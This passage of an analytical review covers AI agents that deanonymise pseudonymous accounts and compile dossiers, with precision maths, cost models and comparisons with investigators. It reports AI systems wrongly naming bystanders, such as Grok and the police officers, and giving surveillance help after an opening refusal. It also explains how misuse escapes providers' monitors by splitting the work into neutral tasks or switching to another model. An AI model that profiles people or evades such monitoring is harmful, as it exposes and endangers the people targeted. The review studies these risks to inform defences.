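The counts for Hacker News add up to 337, leaving one user unaccounted for, which makes no real difference. The small groups are a bigger problem because they make the precision estimates uncertain. With nine correct names out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 60% to 98%, and for the academics it runs from about 49% to 88%. The Reddit results don't show that the agent was more precise with one group than with the other.

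The difference in recall is more informative. According to the researchers, many of the career posters discussed ordinary software topics without mentioning an employer, a project or a qualification that would set them apart. The academics' profiles still included their research interests and institutions, and few people share the same combination of the two. As in the film experiment, the agent had little success identifying people who had revealed few details about themselves.

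Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these forum users were easier to find than most people with pseudonymous accounts, because they weren't trying to hide who they were. They also all had a page under their real name. Someone who uses a pseudonym to discuss an illness or criticise an employer may avoid mentioning the kind of detail that the editing left in, and may have no professional profile.

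The answers could also have leaked. The researchers edited the profiles they gave the agent but not the users' actual pages, so an agent that found the original Hacker News account could have followed its link to LinkedIn. This probably doesn't explain most of the 226 successes, because the agent worked from a summary, which makes it harder to find the original posts by searching for their wording. The closed-world tests didn't have this problem because they didn't involve the live web.

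At 90% precision, the agent's recall was 67%, compared with 54% to 55% for the pipeline, which had a supplied pool of 89,000 accounts. But the pipeline started from names and looked for accounts, and was tested on a different and larger set of people. The comparison shows only that an agent can do well without a supplied pool when its targets are highly visible. Wen and Li's agents were much less precise on synthetic interviews until the researchers discarded low-confidence answers.

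### From a name to a profile

In the other studies of open-web agents, the agent started with its target's name. Their results therefore show how much an agent can find out when profiling a named person, whether the name came from deanonymising an account or from a company website. They don't show whether an agent can identify the owner of a pseudonymous account.

Gathering public facts about a named person can be harmful even if none of the facts is secret. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) traces how courts have recognised this idea. In 2014 the EU's highest court ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice was public. American courts have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the constitution, even though anyone could have observed each movement.

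A search can also start from a face. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that matches a face and then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

An agent that has a person's name still needs record linkage, because it has to decide which pages are about the right person. Lin, Pi and colleagues tested this step separately in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation using publicly available information.) Given only a name, their system searched for pages, extracted facts from them, and stored the people, organisations and publications in a network. It then merged duplicates, reconciled different names for the same thing, and chose between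 conflicting facts.

The ten targets were members of the research team, and the system could not use leaked data, data brokers or private accounts. An analyst also profiled each target by hand, with no time limit. Accuracy below is the share of claims that were correct, and coverage is the share of known facts that each method found.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Fields with contradictions | Time |
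| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents without the clean-up stage | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Agents with the clean-up stage | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| Analyst working by hand | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

Cleaning up the network cut the share of wrong claims from 33% to 19% but barely changed coverage. The agents had already found most of what they were going to find, and many of their mistakes still came from linking records incorrectly, even though they could read every page.

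The analyst was slower but clearly better. Since nearly a fifth of the system's claims were wrong, someone who needed a reliable profile would have to check them. If checking took more than 2.7 hours, the system would save no time, and its profile would still lack more facts than the analyst's. Lin and colleagues conclude that automation moves the work from collecting information to verifying it.

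These figures are rough, since the paper describes its findings as qualitative and refers to final runs that had not yet been settled. The answer key may also have favoured the analyst, because it came from the manual search, with corrections from the targets. The targets were the researchers' own teammates, a convenient choice for a study that needs consent, but their publications, code and university pages leave far more to find about them than about most people.

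An attacker may not need such a complete or accurate profile. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of targeted phishing by Heiding and colleagues, in which agents gathered public information and produced comprehensive profiles for 88% of targets. The agents then used the profiles to write emails, and people clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. A phishing email can work with one or two correct facts about someone's job, so the 88% figure measures how useful the profiles were for phishing, not how many of the facts were correct or whether the agents could have identified an unknown person.

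### Agents against private investigators

Paleka and colleagues gave agents the harder job of answering intrusive questions about people's families, relationships and homes. They also compared the agents with professionals, which the earlier naming studies had not done. Lermen and colleagues had only estimated that an agent could do in minutes what might take an investigator hours.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for a Russian security news site, that the agent began with a person's name and enough information to distinguish them from namesakes. It could use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search past data leaks. Anyone can use these sources, but they go well beyond what people have chosen to post about themselves, and beyond what Lin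 and colleagues allowed.

Three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, worked on the same 88 questions about seven volunteers. They could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

| Who answered | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators, working for about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent with a small budget | $16 | 55% |
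| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

At equal accuracy, the agent was therefore about 18 times cheaper. With the larger budget, it was more accurate and still cost only a quarter as much. It also correctly answered 15 questions that no investigator did. Lermen and colleagues had expected agents to improve on skilled investigators mainly in cost, but these answers suggest that agents also find things investigators miss, at least within four hours.

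It is unclear how much more the investigators would have found with more time. The volunteers who later read full dossiers about themselves gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to produce one, over seven times as long as the investigators had. The investigators also couldn't interview anyone, visit the places where the volunteers lived or use certain offline sources, as they might in a normal case. The test measured their skill at online research, which is only part of their job.

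The sample is also very small, at seven volunteers. Each accounts for 12 or 13 of the 88 questions, so an agent that did unusually well on one person could gain up to 14 points. The gap between 55% and 78% probably reflects a real difference, but its size could easily change with seven other people. The small-budget result and the claimed 18-fold saving that depends on it are similarly imprecise.

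However, the agent's advantage was over a demanding baseline, because the investigators were experienced and could use AI themselves. The result doesn't show how much an agent would help an untrained person, although someone who can pay $16 for the same answers may not need to learn the skills. Replication by other researchers would be useful, because three of the four people behind the test also worked on the Hacker News study.

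### What the volunteers thought of their dossiers

For a larger part of the study, Paleka and colleagues had the agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers. Each dossier cost around $100 and contained about 12,800 words and 12 photographs on average. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, 89 of the volunteers read their whole dossier and assessed it.

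Readers rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. About 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover, and the median reader found 11 items surprising. Twenty-seven percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. Antipov adds that 12% doubted whether a human investigator could have produced such a detailed dossier.

The agent inferred several of the surprising findings from information that no single page contained in full. It found that the dates of two relationships overlapped, which exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought was "well hidden". It worked out a home address from the name of a family's email domain. It also linked one volunteer to their father, although neither had ever publicly mentioned the other as a relative. Removing one's own posts therefore gives incomplete protection, because relatives,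 employers and former partners leave traces too.

Some dossiers also linked the volunteer to anonymous accounts. In those cases the agent did deanonymise the accounts, but it started from a known person and looked for accounts belonging to them. This direction is easier in one important respect, because the agent can learn a great deal about the person before it starts looking. The published results don't include a success rate for this task.

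The volunteers may differ from the general public in ways that affect these results in opposite directions. Some of the evidence came from software projects and academic papers, which suggests the sample included programmers and researchers, who tend to be easy to find online. But people with something serious to hide are less likely to volunteer for such a study, so 27% could underestimate the share of people a dossier might harm. The 51 or so volunteers who didn't complete the assessment may also have had less interesting dossiers, or more upsetting ones.

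### Mistakes in the dossiers

Almost all of the readers (97%) found at least one mistake, which is likely even at a low error rate because a long dossier contains hundreds of claims. In a detailed check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. If 3% of claims are false and mistakes are independent, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim.

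A low error rate can still leave many false claims. If there is one checkable claim for every 25 words, an average dossier contains about 500, of which 15 would be false. Readers judged that 13% of the false statements could do significant harm, which would be about two per person.

One volunteer's family had set up a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent listed the cat as the volunteer's sister. This is a familiar kind of linkage error, in which a name and a family connection match but the record belongs to somebody else. In a more serious case, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career.

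The volunteers could spot these mistakes because they knew the truth about themselves. An employer or a stalker reading the same dossier would not know which claims were false, and those claims would be mixed in with hundreds of true, well-supported ones. Of the volunteers, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile people, and 14% said assistants should usually help.

### An attempt to mislead the agent

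Paleka and colleagues also tested whether planting false details could protect someone. One volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The aim was to get false information into the dossier, or at least make the agent waste its budget.

Neither worked. The agent compared the altered details with other sources and noted in the dossier that the volunteer seemed to be using mild, deliberate obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and checking whether she existed used just 5% more of the budget. The attempt also revealed to the agent that the volunteer had something to protect.

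Older linkage methods could also tolerate a false birth year. The agent added the ability to look for other sources when two conflicted, and to treat the conflict as a clue.

One person's experience is weak evidence about decoys in general, and this case was a hard test of the defence. The volunteer had already left years of accurate information online and changed only a few details of it. The agent also had the volunteer's name, so a false birth year could not lead it to someone else. For someone posting under a pseudonym, a consistent false home town could matter much more, because the agent might use it to decide where to look and never find the right person.

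## False matches when the right person may not be in the pool

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests in which every account had a match to find. The Hacker News agent, for example, looked only for people who had a LinkedIn profile. Someone unmasking accounts in practice doesn't know which of them have a match in the pool.

### Precision and the match prior

Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for how precision depends on the match prior, π, which is the chance that an account has a match in the pool. It uses three rates:

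- True positive rate (TPR): among accounts with a match, the share for which the tool returns the right person. This is the same as recall.
- False match rate (FMR): among accounts with a match, the share for which it returns the wrong person.
- False positive identification rate (FPIR): among accounts without a match, the share for which it returns anyone at all.

If someone runs the tool on T accounts, about πT have a match and (1 − π)T do not. The tool returns πT × TPR right names. It also returns πT × FMR wrong names for accounts that had a match, and (1 − π)T × FPIR wrong names for accounts that had none. Precision is the number of right names divided by the number of all names, so T cancels out:

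precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Suppose a tool has a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 3% and an FPIR of 2%. For 10,000 accounts, it would produce these results:

| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 150 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 8 | 625 | 38 | 175 | 75% |
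| 1 in 100 | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 200 | 0.25% |

The tool is equally good in every row. A closed-world test measures only the first row, where the FPIR has no effect. In the fourth row, the FPIR accounts for nearly all the errors. The third row roughly fits the Netflix data, since Netflix released the records of about one subscriber in eight.

The match prior depends on how the attacker chooses targets. It may be high for accounts that discuss working at a company whose staff list the attacker holds, and tiny for random accounts checked against the same list. Attackers rarely know the prior, so they can't work out their precision even if they know all three rates.

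### Abstaining more often

To reach 90% precision when one account in 100 has a match, an attacker has to make the tool abstain more often. Rearranging the formula gives a maximum FPIR of π(TPR/9 − FMR)/(1 − π). If the other two rates stayed the same, the tool could name someone for only about one in 3,900 accounts without a match, instead of one in 50.

A stricter threshold also rejects correct matches, so the other rates won't stay the same. If recall fell to 20% and the FMR to 0.5%, the limit would tighten to about one in 5,700, because fewer correct matches allow fewer false ones at the same precision. The attacker can reach 90% precision only if some correct matches score higher than almost every stranger.

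Embedding similarity is a poor way to tell whether someone is in the pool. Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 Reddit users whose later comments were in the pool and 5,000 whose later comments were not, and ranked them all by similarity to their closest candidate. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance. In a pool of 10,000, most people evidently resemble some candidate, whether or not they are in the pool.

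### When one account in 10,000 has a match

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that recall stayed at 9% or more, at 90% precision, even when they set π to one in 10,000. They measured the three rates on the two groups of 5,000 and then put different values of π into the formula, so they did not need 10,000 unmatchable accounts for every matchable one.

They could do this only for embedding search, with and without reasoning. They have no result for rare matches with their strongest method, which uses the tournament, because its rankings depend on which other accounts are in the batch. They also warn that the estimates have high variance when π is small and that repeating the attack often enough to fix this would cost too much.

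The 9% figure is too uncertain to be of much use when matches are this rare. With 9% recall and a π of one in 10,000, 90% precision requires an FPIR of at most one in a million. The experiment had only 5,000 unmatchable accounts, so returning a name for just one of them would have meant an FPIR of one in 5,000 and a precision of about 4%. The tool must therefore have returned no names for any of them at the threshold behind the 9% figure.

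The researchers used the same 5,000 accounts to pick that threshold, choosing the one with the highest recall that met the precision target. The threshold must therefore lie above the score of the highest-scoring unmatchable account, and one unusual account could move it a long way. Recall levels off at about 9% as π shrinks because, once the threshold is above every unmatchable account's score, there are no more errors in the sample to count.

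New accounts would probably produce some errors. If we drew one more unmatchable account from the same population, it would have a one in 5,001 chance of outscoring all 5,000. The best guess for the FPIR is therefore about one in 5,000, which gives a precision of about 4% instead of 90%. The 95% upper limit is about 0.06%, which gives a precision of 1.5%. The true rate could also be far lower, but showing that it is one in a million would take millions of accounts. At 9% recall, the data support 90% precision with reasonable confidence only when at least one account in 18 or so has a match.

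Larger pools also produce more false matches, because each search makes more comparisons. An FPIR of one in a million in a pool of 10,000 people would rise to about one in 10,000 in a pool of a million. Lermen and colleagues varied the pool size and the match prior separately, but a search across a large platform may involve both a huge pool and rare matches.

### Whether false-positive rates carry over

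Lermen and colleagues expect their false-positive rate to carry over to ordinary accounts, even though their recall probably won't. They see "no reason why a well-calibrated attacker should make more wrong guesses" about the average person. If an account reveals less, the tool should be less confident and abstain more often.

Results from Wen and Li partly support this. Across all their configurations, agents gave the right name with high confidence for 51% of the interviews with professors but only 6% of those with actors. Of the high-confidence names, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. That works out to about six wrong names per 100 attempts for professors and six or seven for actors. The rate of wrong names was nearly the same for both groups, but precision was almost half lower for actors because the agents correctly named far fewer of them.

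A bigger weakness in the argument is that most of these tests measured only one of the two false-positive rates. Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment and in the agent tests on forum users had a match, so the wrong names in those tests count only towards the FMR. The FPIR is usually much more important for ordinary accounts, but Lermen and colleagues measured it only on the split Reddit histories.

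Wen and Li's data allow a rough upper estimate of the FPIR for an agent on the open web. When the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, the right name never appeared in its search results for 47% of the interviews. Those interviewees resemble targets who can't be found. The agent gave high-confidence names for 36% of all the interviews, and about 94% of those names were right. Even if every wrong name was for someone who never appeared in the results, the agent wrongly named about 5% of such people, which is low for a model told to identify everyone. The figures also imply that it correctly named about 63% of the findable people. But if only one target in 100 were findable, about 89% of the names given by an agent with that recall and a 5% FPIR would be wrong.

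The false-positive rate may also vary between groups. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the Reddit career posters and 20% of the Reddit academics (five of 25). If the true rate were 7%, the agent would give five or more wrong names in a group of 25 about 3% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but far from certain.

If the difference is real, people with similar profiles may explain it. The academics probably shared their institutions and research interests with close colleagues, so a wrong candidate could fit well. The career posters had sparser profiles, and the agent mostly returned no name for them. Sparse profiles may therefore be less likely to produce false matches than detailed ones that also fit somebody else. Wen and Li similarly suggest that actors are hard to tell apart because large casts share the same credits.

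### How far to trust a model's confidence

The claim about false-positive rates assumes a well-calibrated attacker, one whose stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Some models are much better calibrated than others. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong author with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, so an attacker using this method would depend heavily on the confidence score to decide when to discard a name.

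A confidence threshold that works for one model may fail for another. Wen and Li's agents labelled their confidence in words. For the six strongest configurations, names marked "High" were nearly as reliable as those marked "Very High". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "Very High" names were right, but only 44% of the "High" ones were.

A model's calibration can change with the tools available to it. When Wen and Li took away web search, Kimi K3 gave far fewer high-confidence names, and over 93% of them were still right. But the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's candidates with a high-confidence label rose from 15% to 60%, while the precision of its "Very High" names fell from 99% to 55%.

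Repeating the search is another way to test a name. Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, and 124 produced a high-confidence result. Sixty of these results identified the dataset itself, and three identified businesses. Wen and Li reran the agent on those 60 interviews, which brought the total matched to a specific person to 72. They then repeated these searches up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Only 42 of the 72 names met this test. Some of the 42 may still be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

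*DualStake* (2026) reports that agents doing long research tasks are usually overconfident unless they have had dedicated calibration training. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that such training can improve search agents' calibration with little loss of accuracy, and that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar questions. Neither paper tested agents on identifying people, a task in which the correct answer may be missing more often than in ordinary research questions.

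### Wrong hypotheses and planted evidence

An agent may also be slow to reject a candidate it has already chosen. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. It concludes that the confidence scores are useful for ranking answers but not as probabilities, so they can help find the most promising names on a list but not decide whether the top name is a strong enough match to accept.

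In Wen and Li's tests, agents usually identified the right person when that person's name appeared in their search results. When they failed to do so despite finding the name, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time, rather than giving a vague description or no answer.

Wen and Li also replaced true details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones. This changed less than 1% of the text and cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%. But several of the reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fitted the remaining facts. This was correct here because the contradictions were fake, but an agent that had picked the wrong person could dismiss real contradictions in the same way.

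False details could also lead an agent to a bystander. Wen and Li argue that tests of defences that use false details should count both right and wrong identifications, because sending an attacker after somebody else only moves the harm. Someone could also cause a false match deliberately by imitating another person. In Desai and colleagues' experiment with imitated Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5 often attributed its own imitations to the user it was copying, so a model could both write the false evidence and match it to the wrong person.

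### Two public misidentifications

In 2026, police in Hampshire, England, released footage of officers arresting a student who had just been stabbed. Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, wrongly named two people as the officers. Full Fact's *It escalated to a quite horrendous point* reports that one of the two people named had left the force more than a year before the arrest. She faced abuse from thousands of people, and police temporarily moved her for her safety. Grok later acknowledged the error. According to V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026), the Home Secretary said a male officer wrongly linked to the case also had to move to protect himself and his family.

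The police had not named the officers, so there may have been no reliable public source for the right answer. The FPIR measures errors in this situation, and Grok should have returned no name. The false claim also spread through social media posts that used an old photograph of the woman, who was alarmed that people were using Grok to check facts. If Grok took the names from such posts, its answer added no new evidence, although it may have looked like independent confirmation.

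The other case involved a face rather than text. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) describes an Oklahoma resident who spent six months in jail after facial recognition software matched her to a suspect in bank fraud cases in Maryland. Such a match can be a useful lead, but the authorities relied on it without properly verifying it. Software that searches for the most similar face can return a look-alike, just as a search for the most similar profile can.

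### Who can tolerate errors

Whether 20% precision is good enough depends on how much someone gains by acting on a right name and loses by acting on a wrong one. If B is the gain, C is the loss and p is the chance that the name is right, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C/(B + C). If the loss is nine times the gain, the name has to be more than 90% likely to be right. If the loss is a hundredth of the gain, a 1% chance is enough.

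A journalist who publishes a wrong name may face a lawsuit and lose readers' trust, so C is high. Indicator interviewed an investigator who had used facial recognition to identify people in the Epstein files. The investigator considered it much better to leave someone unidentified than to give the wrong name, and chose conservative settings that missed many more people than they misidentified. The investigator still ended up looking through 25,000 images by hand.

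A blackmailer has much less to lose from a mistake. In the earlier example with one matchable account in 100, the tool returned 251 names, of which 50 were right. A blackmailer could threaten all 251 people and see who paid. 201 of them would be threatened over an account that wasn't theirs. The replies would help the blackmailer tell right matches from wrong ones, which the investigator had to do by hand.

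Harassers may not need to identify the right person. A plausible name is enough if they want to punish someone for a post or just join in. In the Hampshire case, the target had nothing to do with the arrest, but that did not make the abuse less severe.

Official investigators don't always face consequences for their errors either. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that the US immigration agency ICE pays contractors bonuses for locating people within 7 or 14 days, and that nobody has published how the contractors check their accuracy. It also reports that ICE's facial recognition app returned two different wrong names for the same woman. A bonus raises B, and C stays close to zero unless contractors lose money or work when they find the wrong person.

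## What it costs to identify or profile one person

Even a blackmailer who can tolerate some wrong names has to pay to find the right ones. The high cost of identifying people used to protect most pseudonymous accounts, and the clearest uplift from agents is that they lower it. But the prices researchers publish usually cover only the search, which may be the cheapest part of identifying someone.

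### A cost model

Suppose someone tries to identify the owners of N accounts. They spend F once to build a tool, then c on each attempt. A share π of the owners can be found at all. The tool has recall R and precision P, so it returns 1/P names for every right one, and (1 − P)/P of these are wrong. Each name costs k to check, and each wrong name costs the attacker w on average, which is close to zero if the checks catch nearly all of them. Then:

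cost per correct identification = (F/N + c)/(πR) + k/P + w(1 − P)/P

The cost of each correct identification is the cost per attempt divided by recall, if everyone can be found and we ignore set-up, checking and mistakes. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile they gave their agent. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, a recall of 67%, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. For the career posters on Reddit, recall was 25%, which puts the cost at $4 to $16.

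The other terms can easily be larger. The table below assumes that the attacker spends $10,000 building the tool and half an hour checking each name, at the $72 an hour that the private investigators in the dossier study charged. The $10,000 and the half hour are invented figures. The last column also assumes that only one account in 100 has an owner who can be found, and that the agent wrongly names someone for 5% of the others, which is the rough upper estimate from the previous section.

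| Cost per correct identification | 338 accounts, all findable | 33,800 accounts, all findable | 33,800 accounts, 1 in 100 findable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up | $44 | $0.44 | $44 |
| Search | $1.50–$6 | $1.50–$6 | $150–$600 |
| Checking | $40 | $40 | $306 |
| Total | $86–$90 | $42–$46 | $500–$950 |

In the second column, checking costs at least six times as much as searching, so better models would not lower that total much unless they also reduced the checking. In the third column, most of the money goes on people who were never findable and on names that turn out to be wrong. The $1.50 figure applies only to an attacker who picks findable targets and trusts whatever the agent returns.

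### Who becomes worth the trouble

Paleka and colleagues write that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". In the model, an attacker targets someone only if a correct identification is worth more than it costs.

An investigator who spent four hours on each account, and was right as often as the Hacker News agent, would cost about $430 per correct name. Suppose a blackmailer has a list of 1,000 findable accounts. Ten of the owners would be worth $1,000 each to him, 100 would be worth $100 each, and 890 would be worth $10 each. With the investigator, only the first ten are worth pursuing. With an agent and half an hour of checking, at about $46 per correct name, 110 are. If he skips the checking and doesn't care about mistakes, all 1,000 are.

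Only attackers who don't first check for compromising information target the people who have the least of it. These attackers also threaten the most bystanders.

Attackers with a fixed budget can also reach more people by using agents. At the prices in the investigator comparison, $10,000 would pay for professional research on 35 people or agent research on 625, with the same share of questions answered correctly. Full dossiers on a million people, at about $100 each, would cost $100 million, which a government could afford but a stalker could not. Casoria and Romano report a cost of $0.14 to $0.18 per social-media profile, so a million profiles would cost less than $200,000 if the platforms let anyone collect that much data.

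### Published costs side by side

These are the main published figures, some of them converted to a cost per person or per correct match:

| Task | Human cost | Cost with software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infer eight attributes from a Reddit account (Staab and colleagues) | $4.30 | $0.04 |
| Profile a Twitter user (Du and colleagues) | $30, estimated | $0.59 |
| Profile a participant from social media (Casoria and Romano) | not measured | $0.14–$0.18 |
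| Answer 55% of intrusive questions about a named person (Paleka and colleagues) | $284 | $16 |
| Write a dossier on a named person (Paleka and colleagues) | about $2,200, estimated | about $100 |
| Name the owner of an edited Hacker News profile (Lermen and colleagues) | not measured | $1.50–$6 per correct name |
| Match a person in a UK labour survey (Office for National Statistics) | about $1,800 per correct match | not measured |
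| Find a known person's searches in Google's data (d'Entremont and colleagues) | not measured | €105 of labour per confirmed match |

The rows give costs for different tasks, so they can't be ranked by efficiency. Reading an account for eight attributes is only the extraction step, and its four-cent cost doesn't include identifying the person. The dossiers and the questions about named people don't involve identification.

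The human costs also vary in how they were calculated. Some use recorded hours or real fees, but the $2,200 for a dossier is a rougher estimate. 爱范儿 explains that it multiplies the investigators' rate of $72 an hour by 30 hours, the median guess of the volunteers, most of whom had presumably never done such work. The labour-survey figure applies the same rate to about 25 hours per correct match, although the people who did that test may have earned much less.

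Most of the software costs leave out the time spent building the system and checking its results. The Google test's €105 does include planning and some review, so it is the most realistic guide to what a whole operation costs, but searching such short histories was unusually hard.

In studies that report the cost of the same task for both software and people, the software is between 18 and about 100 times cheaper. The smallest ratio comes from the only comparison with experienced investigators who could use AI themselves, and the larger ones come from comparisons with researchers who did the work by hand.

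### Money, time and skill

Saving time can matter even to an attacker with plenty of money. Casoria and Romano's system takes about 508 seconds per profile, so one copy would need about 16 years to profile a million people. A thousand copies would need about six days if the platforms didn't slow them down. Hiring and supervising a thousand investigators would be much harder. Speed also helps someone trying to unmask an opponent during an argument.

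A fast search doesn't always save labour, because someone who needs a reliable profile still has to check it, as Lin and colleagues found.

The reduction in skill needed is the least well measured, and the evidence for it comes from existing products. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) recounts a test in which the technology site Futurism asked Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. In reply to very simple requests, Grok gave correct and current home addresses for at least ten of them. The addresses may well have been available from people-search sites already, so the test shows that finding them with Grok takes no skill, but not that finding them was impossible before.

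Building a good agent still takes skill, but people without that skill can use somebody else's. In the cost model, a shared tool reduces F to almost nothing for everyone except its author. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes one such service, which collects a person's comments and has an AI guess where they live and what their politics are. Its developer says it is for the police, but anyone can sign up.

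### Data that is hard to get

Platforms have made bulk collection harder, which limits what an agent can read. Casoria and Romano trace this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Platforms then restricted their official interfaces for software, so anyone building profiles now usually has to scrape web pages. Platforms counter scraping with rate limits, bot detection, and account bans.

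Users' privacy settings also affect how hard they are to profile. Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, while LinkedIn shows less of a profile to people who aren't connected to its owner. Casoria and Romano consider these controls increasingly fragile, because language models can extract facts from messy pages and infer some of what users have hidden.

Contracts and courts provide weaker protection. Two American cases on Casoria and Romano's list had different outcomes. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably didn't break the federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a judge ruled in 2024 that Meta's terms didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out.

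Lermen and colleagues suggest rate limits, scraping detection and restrictions on bulk exports as defences. These should hinder a matching pipeline much more than an open-web agent. At one profile per second, copying the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their experiment would take about a day, and copying 100 million would take more than three years. An agent looking for one person might need only a few dozen pages, so no limit that ordinary users could tolerate would stop it.

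Some of the most useful records cost money. Buying commercial data doubled the number of correct matches in the UK labour-survey test. Doubling recall halves the labour cost per correct match, so the savings can cover even a fairly high price for the records. Sherman's main concern is that chatbots will pass on what data brokers sell, and if they do so for free, the price of those records will no longer protect anyone.

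### How often models refuse

Lin and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often refused to compile a profile of a named person. They don't give a refusal rate, and they note that a custom system built on language models could still compile one.

Measured refusal rates range from zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with AutoProfiler's requests to 89% for Claude Fable 5.2 in one version of the authorship test. In the experiment with split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues had to drop 83 users, well under 1% of the total, because a model refused to summarise their comments. It refused because of inappropriate content in the comments, not because of privacy.

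*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) reports the widest test of surveillance requests, run on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of 55 plainly worded requests (60%). The test also included 55 requests with adversarial wording. Of all 110 requests, 17 were about profiling, locating or unmasking individuals, and ChatGPT helped with 12 of those.

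Hussain stresses that these figures describe the chosen requests, not how often ChatGPT helps people with surveillance in general. Some requests resembled ordinary technical work, such as building a facial recognition system for several cameras. The test also measured advice and code, so a user would still have had to carry out the surveillance. But some replies began with a refusal and then gave detailed instructions, so counting only the stated refusals would make the model look safer than it was.

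A model's refusal to identify someone costs the attacker almost nothing, so if the model refuses half the targets, the cost of each correct name among the rest hardly changes. Refusals do protect the people the model won't look for, at least from that model.

### Can providers detect the work?

AI companies can also monitor how customers use their models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because their pipeline summarises text, searches for similar texts and ranks the results. Thousands of legitimate businesses make the same requests every day, for example to match job applicants with vacancies, so a monitor that checks one request at a time may find nothing suspicious.

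Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply from a provider. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The company doesn't claim to catch everything, and accepts that sophisticated users continually test its defences.

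These cases show that monitoring can work when a customer runs a long operation and leaves evidence of its purpose. They don't answer the objection from Lermen and colleagues, because nobody can count the operations that Anthropic missed. Someone looking for one former partner, or splitting the work into neutral-looking tasks, would leave much less evidence.

In an earlier case, reported by Nover in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, OpenAI discovered a tool for tracking anti-Chinese posts on social media because the tool's developers had used OpenAI's models to debug the code. OpenAI would probably have seen nothing if they had debugged it themselves, because the tool ran on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, and nobody monitors a model that runs on the user's own computers. Users can also take a request that one company's model refuses to another company's model. Basu (2026),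 in *Anthropic report*, notes that in a case about virus research in Anthropic's report, the requests Claude blocked went to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

According to 爱范儿, the dossier study recommends that AI companies treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority risk and test models for this ability before release, as they already do for cyberattacks. Such tests would at least produce comparable refusal rates, which don't exist now.

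### The old cost in law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, and the distinction depends partly on what it costs to identify someone. Recital 26 considers the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify a person, taking into account the cost, the time required and the available technology. A dataset can therefore become personal data without changing, because identification has become cheaper. An organisation could plausibly argue that nobody would spend $1,800 of skilled labour on each match, but that argument is much harder to make at $6, or even at $46.

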